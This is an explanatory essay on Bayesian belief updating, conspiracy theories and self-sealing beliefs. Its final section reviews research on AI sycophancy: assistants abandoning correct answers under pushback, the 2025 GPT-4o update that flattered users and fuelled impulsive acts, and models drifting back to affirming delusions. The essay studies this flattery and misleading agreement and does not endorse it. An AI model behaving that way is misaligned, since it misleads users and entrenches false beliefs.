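Someone with a stronger prior needs more evidence to change their mind. The same clean audit halves the odds of monitoring whatever the prior, but it lowers a probability of 0.9 by 8 percentage points and a probability of 0.5 by 17. Someone who starts at 0.99 will still think monitoring more likely than not after six independent clean audits, and will change their mind after the seventh.

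Once a is rejected, h can predict the result only through the fallback auxiliaries, so they must make that result nearly certain. The vaguer they are, the more probability h loses. Suppose Dana's fallback is that the software runs only on some days, so that auditors who missed everything else would still have had a 40% chance of catching it. The probability of a clean report given monitoring would then be 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Her odds would fall to 2.7 to 1 and her probability to 0.73, compared with 0.82 if the fallback predicted a clean report with certainty.

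People seem to prefer definite explanations. Gershman cites an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time. The children inferred that something hidden was blocking it rather than accepting that it was unreliable.

The remaining condition, which Gershman calls sparsity, is that only a few auxiliaries have a high probability. If you know that a bag of marbles is nearly all one colour, but not which colour, then after drawing a red marble you will expect the next to be red too. Similarly, if Dana thinks her employer has one settled method of hiding things, she learns a lot about that method from the first clean audit and expects later audits to be clean too. Her probability then follows the right-hand column of the table.

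Gershman also derives from sparsity that, even at the first failure, h and the remaining auxiliaries together predict the result with near certainty. This step looks mistaken because it drops the auxiliaries that the result contradicted and then credits h with the predictions of the rest. Bayes' rule requires averaging h's predictions over all the auxiliaries that its believer thought possible beforehand, including those that turned out wrong. The first audit therefore still lowers the probability of h, though sparsity can keep the second and third from lowering it much further.

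The psychological evidence for sparsity is also mixed. In one study Gershman cites, people proposed rules that might pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, such as "prime numbers". Of these rules, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer. That shows people favor narrow hypotheses, which is different from giving most of their confidence to a few hypotheses. Gershman also notes that one study of how people judge causes found a preference for near-deterministic causes but not for sparse ones.

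Conspiracy theories often fail these conditions because they need many assumptions. Gershman's example is Holocaust denial. Deniers have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million during the Second World War. They may claim that the missing people emigrated, but immigration statistics contradict this. If they then claim that someone falsified the statistics, they have to explain why. Each new claim protects the last one but makes the whole story less probable.

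Dana's belief could lose probability in the same way. After three clean audits, she might decide that the first firm was careless, the second took a bribe and the third checked the wrong server. If each excuse independently had a 1 in 2 chance of being true, the chance that all three were true was 1 in 8. Her odds fall from 9:1 to 1.125:1, a probability of about 0.53, exactly as they did with three independent audits. This is easy to miss when the excuses come one at a time and each sounds plausible, especially if an assistant supplies them.

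### How the same data can divide rational people

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people who share the same evidence and both reason well need not move closer together. In their simplest example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones has white and concludes that Jones is.

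They apply the idea to a well-known 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies. One found that the penalty deterred crime and the other that it did not. Supporters came away more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents more convinced that it doesn't. Many psychologists regarded this as plainly irrational.

Jern and colleagues suppose that a study reaches the truth with probability 0.9 if the experts' consensus is right, but only 0.5 if the consensus is wrong, because of researchers' bias. Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 but thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that most experts believe in it. Bob gives deterrence a probability of 0.2 and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that most experts believe in it, so both expect to be in the minority.

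Now they read one study on each side. If the consensus is right, the chance of getting the two results in that order is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Both therefore take the conflicting studies as evidence that the experts are wrong, and since each disagrees with the supposed experts, each becomes more confident. By Bayes' rule, Alice's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

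Neither is closed to evidence. Had both studies found no deterrence, Alice's confidence would have dropped to 0.54. Conservation of expected evidence applies to her as it does to Dana, so a mixed result can raise her confidence only because other results would have lowered it.

People can diverge in this way only if a third factor, such as who has white or what the experts believe, affects the data by a route other than the hypothesis. If two people disagree only about how likely the hypothesis was to begin with, the same result must move them in the same direction. Dana and a colleague who read the same audit could rationally move further apart if they disagreed about who chose the firm and why. They should then find out who chose it, because arguing about the report will not settle their disagreement.

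Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment can't rule out that people held such assumptions. To control the assumptions, they ran their own experiment with 417 people. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then received two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result pointed to the most common disease and the other to a very rare one. The sensible response was to dismiss the result for the rare disease and become more certain of the original judgement.

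When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of people in this condition became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become *less* certain (40%). Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support" for their account, which seems fair because prior beliefs shifted responses in the predicted direction, but many individuals did not respond as predicted.

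### Do people reason this way?

Another experiment that Gershman describes changed the auxiliary hypothesis directly. Participants played prospectors choosing between two mines that each yielded gold or rocks at a fixed rate. In one version, a tycoon sometimes replaced a mine's contents with gold, and in the other, a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Nobody told the players when this happened. Players who found rocks could blame the bandit but not the tycoon, and they learned more from bad results in the tycoon version. They were also somewhat too optimistic overall.

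*Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* provides less support for the Bayesian account. In its first experiment, 119 people formed a view from a report, then received conflicting information and explained the conflict. Only 37% of their answers questioned the original report. That could still be rational, since by the formula something else is often more likely to be at fault. The second experiment varied how credible the sources were, which should affect what people blame, and found no effect on how often people invented auxiliary hypotheses. But with only 29 participants, it could easily have missed an effect.

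In *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2018), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum rejects the Bayesian account of belief change. He grants that its defenders can explain much stubbornness by supposing suitable priors, so he looks for behaviour that no prior could explain. His main example is a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson. Participants read a made-up article reporting that scholars had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the son of God. Believers who thought the article was false kept their faith unchanged, while those who accepted it as true came to believe more strongly that Jesus was the son of God.

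These believers accepted the article, when an ordinary rescue would have been to dismiss it, and still became more confident in the belief it contradicted. Mandelbaum says no Bayesian could do this. He attributes it to a "psychological immune system", in which evidence against a belief that is part of someone's identity causes discomfort, and they strengthen the belief to relieve it.

Jern and colleagues also model Batson's result. They suggest that, on a Christian worldview, true believers should expect their faith to be challenged, so the article fits that worldview. But their model treats the article only as a challenge to Christians and leaves out whether the letters are genuine. It is hard to see how someone who thinks the apostles privately admitted the truth could take the article as support for Christianity, so Mandelbaum's objection still stands. He also doubts the model of the death-penalty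 study, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, while Alice and Bob underestimate it.

Mandelbaum's case depends heavily on Batson's experiment, because his other evidence is weaker. He relies on *When Prophecy Fails*, whose account of the flood group is unreliable, and on a 1999 review by Lorne Dawson for the figure that 12 of 13 groups grew more committed after a failed prophecy. Kelly found serious errors in that review. For example, it counted a Canadian group as a survivor although its own source said the group was already defunct. Mandelbaum also lists several experiments, on topics from coffee to the Kennedy assassination, as cases of people strengthening a belief after evidence against it. According to Jern and colleagues, most of these experiments gave participants evidence on both sides. In the coffee study, the heavy coffee drinkers whose belief was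 under threat did not change it.

Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief-Updating?*, replies to Mandelbaum that such behaviour is compatible with a mind that only approximates Bayesian reasoning. This may be right, but if every departure from Bayes' rule counts as approximation, the Bayesian account of the mind itself becomes unfalsifiable. Gershman considers the same worry and answers that researchers can measure someone's prior and likelihoods separately, after which Bayes' rule allows only one posterior. In such tests, people typically use both the prior and the likelihoods but give one of them too much weight. When Gershman wrote, nobody had yet run such a test on the use of auxiliary hypotheses.

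Mandelbaum's objection is about how people actually change their beliefs, so Dana's arithmetic still describes how she should change hers. But the objection suggests she is least likely to follow that arithmetic if she has told her friends she is being watched and has come to see herself as the one person in the office who isn't fooled. A clean audit would then threaten her self-image as well as her belief about her employer.

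## When resistance to evidence is irrational

Dana can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a clean audit should lower her confidence, but only after she has decided how likely monitoring was before the audit and how far to trust the auditors. If she starts out suspicious enough of everyone, she can follow the rule perfectly and hardly change her mind. Philosophers have debated this problem mostly in connection with conspiracy theories, where the people under suspicion have a motive to produce misleading evidence.

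### What the Watergate investigators had to assume

In 1999 the philosopher Brian Keeley wrote that conspiracy theories were the only theories he knew of whose believers take evidence against them as evidence for them. To believers, the more proof the authorities offer for the official story, the more they seem to want everyone to accept it. Keeley thought this was less arbitrary than it looks. Conspirators, unlike the atoms that physicists study, try to mislead investigators, so it is reasonable to expect some false evidence.

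Two of Keeley's examples were Watergate and Iran-Contra. After burglars broke into the Democratic Party's offices at the Watergate in 1972, the Nixon administration denied any involvement. Anyone who still suspected the White House had to suppose that officials were lying, which is the kind of assumption that protects a conspiracy theory. The officials were lying, and Oval Office recordings exposed Nixon's part in the conspiracy. He resigned in 1974. Keeley argued that investigators who insisted on falsifiability would have dropped such suspicions too early and might never have uncovered the plots.

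The Nixon case shows that an investigation should not end just because the suspects deny wrongdoing. This does not make unfalsifiable beliefs acceptable, because the suspicion about Nixon was testable. Investigators demanded recordings that could have supported his denials.

Keeley thought that believers who keep explaining away evidence have to distrust more and more people and institutions, until the theory demands more scepticism "than we can stomach". That description seems right, but people differ in how much they can stomach. Dana might give up her theory if she had to suspect three audit firms and her friend in the IT department, but someone who already distrusted all of them would see no reason to give it up.

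### Beliefs that no ordinary evidence could change

Napolitano accepts that believing in a conspiracy justifies discounting some of the evidence against it. But her definition of a conspiracy theory requires believers to discount all the evidence they could ordinarily come across, and she denies that the belief can justify this. Since nobody can rationally be certain of a secret plot, discounting all of it would be rational only if every piece of apparent counterevidence were equally likely with and without the plot.

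Whether evidence could always be irrelevant to a theory depends on how specific the theory is. Napolitano compares two versions of the belief that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. In the specific version, officials had the Twin Towers demolished with nano-thermite, an incendiary material secretly planted on the steel beams. If so, somebody must have carried an enormous amount of it into the buildings unnoticed, and investigators should have found plenty of residue. They did not, which counts against this version.

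The vague version of the 9/11 conspiracy theory holds that some group was behind the attacks and is hiding the truth. If residue tests count against the theory, a believer can reply that the group faked them or brought the towers down in some other way. This version fits any evidence, but Napolitano objects that it predicts nothing and that it is hard to see what could support it apart from distrust of the official account. That distrust is not a reason to believe any particular alternative. Believers can also start with a specific version and revise it whenever evidence turns up against it. This keeps their beliefs consistent, but they are no longer responding to the evidence.

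Her argument is mostly convincing, though it makes vague beliefs look safer from evidence than they are. A vague hypothesis covers several specific ones, so its probability falls when their combined probability falls. Suppose Dana gives a probability of 0.3 to spyware on her laptop, 0.3 to monitoring through the company's servers and 0.4 to no monitoring. Her suspicion that the company reads her messages *somehow* then has a probability of 0.6. If an inspection rules out spyware, the other two possibilities keep their ratio of 3 to 4 but must now add up to 1. Her suspicion therefore falls to 0.43, even though it never specified spyware.

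Napolitano also says we should prefer a more specific explanation to a vague one because it explains more. But the specific explanation can't be more *probable* than the vague claim it implies. Dana may reasonably be more confident that someone reads her messages than that they do it in any particular way. She needs the details to test her belief, but she can hold it without them.

### Three meanings of "self-sealing"

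Napolitano's definition almost directly implies that conspiracy theories are irrational, since someone whom no ordinary evidence could move is plainly not responding to evidence. It is harder to say how many people hold their beliefs this way. Particularists, who think we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own merits, argue that critics have not shown that most believers do. Generalists think there is something wrong with conspiracy theories as a class. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) describes particularism as the currently dominant view among philosophers, but argues against it.

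One particularist reply is that critics use "self-sealing" in three senses. The first is that a believer could always find some way to rescue the theory, but the Duhem–Quine thesis implies this of every theory. The second is that believers resist contrary evidence to some degree, but scientists do too, often with good reason. The third is that believers in practice let nothing count against the theory. According to this reply, only the third is a fault, and critics rely on the first two to make that charge look plausible.

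There is little support for the claim that conspiracy theorists' beliefs are completely impervious to evidence. Napolitano defends it by appealing to the frustration familiar to "anyone who has ever met a conspiracy theorist". Particularists answer that conspiracy theorists find their critics just as frustrating. They also point out that believers often have reasons for alleging a cover-up. For example, people who suspect a plot behind President Kennedy's assassination mention that one of the autopsy doctors burned the first draft of his notes in his fireplace, and that an FBI agent flushed a note from Lee Harvey Oswald down a toilet at his superior's request. Both facts are reasons to trust the official records somewhat less, though neither establishes a plot.

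Particularists can also cite experiments that Costello and colleagues published in 2024, in which short conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average. The reduction lasted, and it occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. This is good evidence that many believers are not completely resistant to evidence. But 20% is an average, so some participants' beliefs may not have weakened at all. Napolitano also counts a belief as self-insulated if evidence can lower the person's confidence only to a certain level, and one conversation can't show whether such a limit exists.

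The experiments also don't show that participants changed their minds as much as the evidence warranted, and the particularist reply overlooks this kind of failure. After three independent clean audits, the probability Dana assigns to monitoring should fall from 0.90 to 0.53. If it falls only to 0.85, she is responding to the evidence but still badly underrating it. Particularists agree that it is irrational to ignore how improbable a cover-up becomes as it grows. Someone who mostly ignores this is making the same mistake to a lesser degree, so total imperviousness to evidence can't be the only fault.

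### Judging a theory by its kind

Boudry offers a more general reason for suspicion. He considers a conspiracy theory unfounded once its defenders can save it only by making the conspirators "preternaturally intelligent and powerful", and he thinks this applies to almost all popular beliefs called conspiracy theories. Particularists reply that the phrase is ambiguous. A theory should not be dismissed because its conspirators are as rich and well informed as Bill Gates, and few theories need conspirators who are close to superhuman. The US health officials who left Black men's syphilis untreated in the Tuskegee study, for instance, deceived the men without unusual powers.

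People can disagree about how many participants a conspiracy would need. Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited study linked a vaccine to autism, supported a theory that scientists had produced fraudulent data. David Grimes, who had published a paper arguing that large conspiracies tend to fail, estimated that this one would need 25,000 to 50,000 people, while Wakefield said it needed five. Grimes had counted everyone who worked for the major drug companies, most of whom would have known nothing about it, and Wakefield had left out anyone who would later have had to defend the fraud. The plausibility of the cover-up depends on who would have needed to know, and a general rule about conspiracy theories does not help much in working that out.

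Boudry also argues that one can always construct a rival conspiracy theory that explains the evidence equally well, much as he and Hofhuis said of epistemic black holes. Particularists answer that evidence can be compatible with two theories without supporting them equally. A foreign intelligence service might leave as few traces on Dana's laptop as her employer would. But her employer has easier access to the laptop and more interest in what she says about work, and her manager made the two remarks. Her suspicion is therefore less arbitrary than it would be if it rested only on the lack of traces.

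Particularists go too far, however, when they say that a general presumption against conspiracy theories becomes irrelevant as soon as someone offers evidence. The presumption can serve as a prior, which still matters after the evidence comes in. Suppose Dana's manager would be ten times as likely to make those remarks if the company were reading her messages. The remarks then raise the probability that her suspicion is true to 71% if one in five suspicions like hers is true, but to only 9% if one in a hundred is.

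It is hard to decide which suspicions to compare with hers. She belongs both to the group of employees who think their company monitors staff and to the group of people who believe in a secret plot against them, and these groups may be right at very different rates. Particularists correctly point out that any theory belongs to many such classes, but we still need a prior, so we should choose the class carefully and admit that the prior is uncertain.

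Some of the dispute is about words. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) defends defining a conspiracy theory as one undermined by the testimony of "epistemic superiors", people better placed to know. Generalism follows from this definition, but we still have to find out who is better placed to know in a given case and whether they are honest. *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism* (Boudry and Napolitano, 2023) proposes dropping both labels.

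### Glorious and desperate rescues

If some resistance to evidence is reasonable, we need a way to distinguish it from the irrational kind. *Bayesian Belief Protection* (Poth and Dolega, 2022) starts from Strevens's formula for dividing the blame for a failed prediction between a central hypothesis and an auxiliary. It also borrows his terms for two ways of rescuing the central hypothesis. A glorious rescue rightly blames the auxiliary, as when astronomers kept Newton's theory and found Neptune. A desperate rescue keeps the central hypothesis by giving up an auxiliary that has better support.

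They regard Watergate as a glorious rescue because the hypothesis of a cover-up led people to expect further evidence, which the recordings supplied. Their example of a desperate rescue is the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips in people through vaccines. When shown a photograph of Gates being vaccinated, a believer might say Gates bribed the nurse to inject salt water.

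Suppose someone thinks the Gates plot has a 10% probability and that the nurses are 95% likely to be honest, whether or not there is a plot. By Strevens's formula, the photograph lowers the probability of the plot to about 0.6%. A second person, who starts with 95% for the plot and 10% for honest nurses, lowers the plot only to 94%. This person has followed the formula correctly and still believes something absurd, so the fault must be in the starting probabilities. Poth and Dolega argue that those probabilities should reflect each assumption's track record. Healthcare workers have a long record of giving people the injections they say they are giving, while little has ever confirmed the theory about Gates.

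They conclude that a rescue is justified only if the central hypothesis was more probable than the auxiliary. That comparison shows which of the two is more likely to be wrong, but not whether the central hypothesis is probable enough to believe. If Dana gave monitoring a probability of 0.3 and competent auditors a probability of 0.2, her suspicion would pass the test, but its probability after a clean audit would be only 0.26. She would have good reason to doubt the auditors, but not enough to conclude that the company was monitoring her.

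A good track record does not guarantee success either. When Le Verrier proposed the planet Vulcan, Newton's theory had an even better record than before because it had led astronomers to Neptune. He had good reason to posit an unseen planet again, but Vulcan did not exist. Calling a rescue "glorious" therefore conflates whether it was reasonable at the time with whether it worked. Poth and Dolega acknowledge that the difference between glorious and desperate rescues often becomes clear only in the long run, and that many glorious ones may once have looked desperate. They leave undecided, for example, whether the belief that the CIA was involved in the American crack epidemic is glorious or desperate.

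Poth and Dolega's approach also helps explain a finding that seems to show plain irrationality. In a 2012 study, Wood and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with two statements: that Osama bin Laden was already dead when US forces reached his compound, and that he was still alive. People who suspected a cover-up were more likely to agree with both. Poth and Dolega suggest that distrust of the government can make each statement more credible, although they can't both be true. Someone could consistently raise their confidence in each from 5% to 20%, but couldn't consistently think each more likely than not.

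### When to give up

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, judged theories by how they develop over time. In what he called a research programme, supporters protect a core theory by changing the auxiliary hypotheses around it. He thought this was legitimate as long as the changes led to new predictions and some of these succeeded. He called a programme degenerating if its supporters only adjusted it to fit evidence that had already gone against them. In 2002 the philosopher Steve Clarke argued that conspiracy theories often follow this pattern. The story of the bribed nurse, for instance, explains the photograph but has led to no further discoveries.

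The usual complaint is that this gives no clear point at which to abandon a programme, since one that has gone badly for years may still recover. Lee Basham, a particularist, objected that Clarke had no usable standard for when a programme has become degenerate, though he blamed Lakatos's approach rather than Clarke. Napolitano avoids the problem by criticising only people whom no ordinary evidence could move, but this leaves out everyone who resists evidence too much but not completely.

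Perhaps there doesn't need to be a single stopping point. Dana can lower her confidence by degrees, and what she should do depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. At a probability of 10%, it still makes sense to keep private chats off her work laptop, because that takes almost no effort, but not to accuse her manager or resign.

Clarke (2026) returned to the subject in a conference talk. If people can add auxiliary hypotheses to any theory indefinitely, critics of conspiracy theories need to explain how a claimed cover-up differs from an ordinary auxiliary. One plausible difference is that a claimed cover-up discredits a source as well as a result. Astronomers who proposed Neptune could still trust their telescopes, and they used one to look for it. If Dana decides that the auditors took a bribe, she also dismisses whatever they report next. She can still test the bribery claim, but only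 by relying on someone she does not yet suspect, and each further accusation leaves fewer such people.

### Religious conviction and delusion

Napolitano limits her argument to empirical beliefs. She leaves open whether people can rationally treat mathematical and other necessary truths as unrevisable. Some metaphysical convictions also fall outside the argument. If I believe the physical world would still exist with nobody to perceive it, I expect to observe exactly what someone who denies it expects, so I have no observations to explain away and none to cite as support.

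Some religious beliefs are like this, such as belief in a creator who never intervenes in the world. Others are empirical, such as Dorothy Martin's prediction of a flood on a particular date. *Conspiracy Theories and Religious Worldviews* (2025) draws an analogy between its two subjects, partly because both emphasize personal explanations, which trace events to someone's intentions. The resemblance is closest when believers accept only evidence that supports their belief. For example, someone might count a patient's recovery as evidence that God answers prayers but say that a death shows nothing, because God's reasons are beyond us. Dana would make the same mistake if only a report of monitoring could change her mind. Someone who trusts God whatever happens, and does not offer recoveries as proof, avoids this mistake.

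Psychiatrists also define delusions partly by their resistance to evidence. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes them as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. This description would also fit Napolitano's conspiracy theorists, so clinicians also consider factors such as whether people in the same culture share the belief and what other symptoms the person has. Conspiracy theories typically spread from person to person and concern public events, whereas a persecutory delusion is usually about the person who has it, and often nobody else believes it.

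These signs do not settle Dana's case, because her suspicion is about herself and she may be the only one who has it. Being watched at work is both an ordinary worry and a common theme of delusions. How she came to believe it matters more. A colleague could understand why her manager's two remarks made her suspicious, even while thinking they were a coincidence. If she had instead become certain because the traffic lights kept turning red on her way to work, she would need a medical assessment, even if the company really was reading her messages.

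## Why AI assistants agree with their users

A colleague who thought the manager's two remarks were a coincidence would probably tell Dana so. An AI assistant is more likely to agree with her. This is partly because of how companies train assistants and what users like, but the conversation itself can also make an assistant more agreeable as it goes on.

### Training on human ratings

To build an assistant, a company takes a language model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Traditionally, the ratings came from people, who compared pairs of answers and picked the better one. A second model, called a preference model, learned to predict their choices so it could score far more answers than people could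 read. If raters tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the assistant will learn to agree.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that AI assistants change their answers to agree with users. The five assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, even though they could name the correct poet.

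To find out whether ratings led assistants to agree with users, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then calculated which features predicted people's choices between the answers. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

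Another test used 266 misconceptions and the preference model behind Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

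Ratings can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during that stage, but the earlier stages probably contributed too.

### The GPT-4o update

The people who judged those misconceptions did not hold them. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are often rating a response about their own beliefs, and they may be less pleased by a correction than those judges were.

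On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update had made several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

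A few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company's pre-release checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had probably helped to make the model sycophantic, and OpenAI then took that approval as one sign that nothing was wrong.

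More recent work suggests that human ratings favour agreement less consistently than this episode implies. In a study for Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings, separating cases where the user was right from cases where they were not. In one of these, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 36% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 25%, a gap of about 11 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but 3.4 for invalid claims about morals and relationships.

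In Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers from competing models, the gap for those invalid claims was 23.4 points. In a third collection, with raters from five countries, the gap was slightly negative, meaning raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Whether raters favor flattery therefore depends a good deal on who they are and what the company asks them for.

Even ratings that mostly reward justified agreement could make a model sycophantic. If the users in the training data are usually right, the model may learn to agree with users instead of checking whether they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not train a model on the ratings, so we don't know how much sycophancy this effect explains.

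### What users prefer

Companies also want people to come back, and people seem to like assistants that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When forum members had judged that the poster behaved badly, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

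They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. Those who talked to an agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

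Across the experiments, participants rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the experiments that compared trust and willingness to use the model again, the agreeable version scored 6–9% higher on trust and 13% higher on willingness to reuse. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, some participants believed the reply came from another person and others believed it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less, but its agreement affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

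In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Without a neutral version, we can't tell how far people were drawn to agreement and how far they were put off by criticism. The researchers say that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral version hard to design. They also asked people whether they would come back, but did not observe whether they did.

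In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, chatbots instructed to validate users made people's political views more extreme and more certain, compared with chatbots without such instructions and with other control conditions. People who used the validating chatbots also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Chatbots that disagreed did not make views less extreme, but people enjoyed them less and were less inclined to use them again.

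A company that wants to reduce sycophancy may lose users without making their beliefs any more accurate if it simply makes its assistant more argumentative. It also can't rely on users to complain, because many don't notice the sycophancy. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' warning about people's "blindness to sycophantic AI".

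People may also trust an assistant for reasons other than agreement. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. Those who heard the case for it found the model more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward. Since they had been unsure beforehand, the model was not just repeating their own opinion.

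Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb a behaviour that brings users back. That seems right for mild flattery, which few people notice. But OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so the incentive is not strong enough to stop developers from correcting sycophancy once it becomes obvious.

### Warm and supportive assistants

Companies often want their assistants to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer also affects its accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

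The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about general facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

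Retraining itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth made the other models less accurate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so a company that relied on those tests would probably have missed the loss of accuracy.

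One explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to soften unwelcome truths, so a model that learns the style from human writing learns the habit too. But the researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, so their training examples may have taught some of the agreement directly. The experiment therefore shows that a common way of making models friendlier also makes them less accurate, but not that friendlier models have to be less accurate.

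The assistant's friendly tone may affect Dana less than the content of its answers. Cheng and colleagues compared warm and machine-like wordings of the same advice and found no clear difference in how strongly people believed they were in the right.

Companies now supplement human ratings with ratings from AI models, and a similar problem can arise there. The AI rater, or judge, usually follows a written list of criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write such criteria for 20 desirable qualities, including supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

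The researchers used each list to train a small Llama model, and trained another copy with a list that favoured the opposite quality. Models trained on the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposite qualities and 37.9% for neutral criteria. Emphasising a desirable quality therefore added only about two points over neutral criteria. They had picked qualities that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and when they tried 20 random ones, the effects went in both directions. Still, all 20 selected pairs differed in the expected direction, and the average difference grew throughout training.

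### The conversation as a cause

An assistant that Dana has used for months may have stored notes about her. To test the effect of such notes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect, so the models were apparently responding to the match between the profile and the message.

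The wording of the message mattered more. When a message signalled that the user was not open to disagreement, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time on average, even without a profile, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it. Dana would probably get a franker answer if she asked what might be wrong with her theory than if she said she knew her employer was reading her messages.

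Earlier replies may also contribute to agreement. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), a post from November, describes simulated conversations between delusional users and versions of Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models affirmed the users' claims during the conversations but correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them separately, so they evidently had the knowledge to object.

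Luthra then tried to correct the models partway through by telling them to be honest, telling them that their replies had made the user more confident, or having them assess their own behaviour. Each time, the models pushed back against the user, but they drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user returned to the original subject. Leaving out the emotional content of the messages had no clear effect, and neither did telling the models that the user held a senior position.

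Luthra suggests this happens because the models condition on their own earlier replies. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including what it has already written. If it has treated Dana's monitoring as real in ten replies, doing so again in the eleventh fits the conversation better than suddenly calling it into doubt, and one brief correction may not outweigh the other ten replies.

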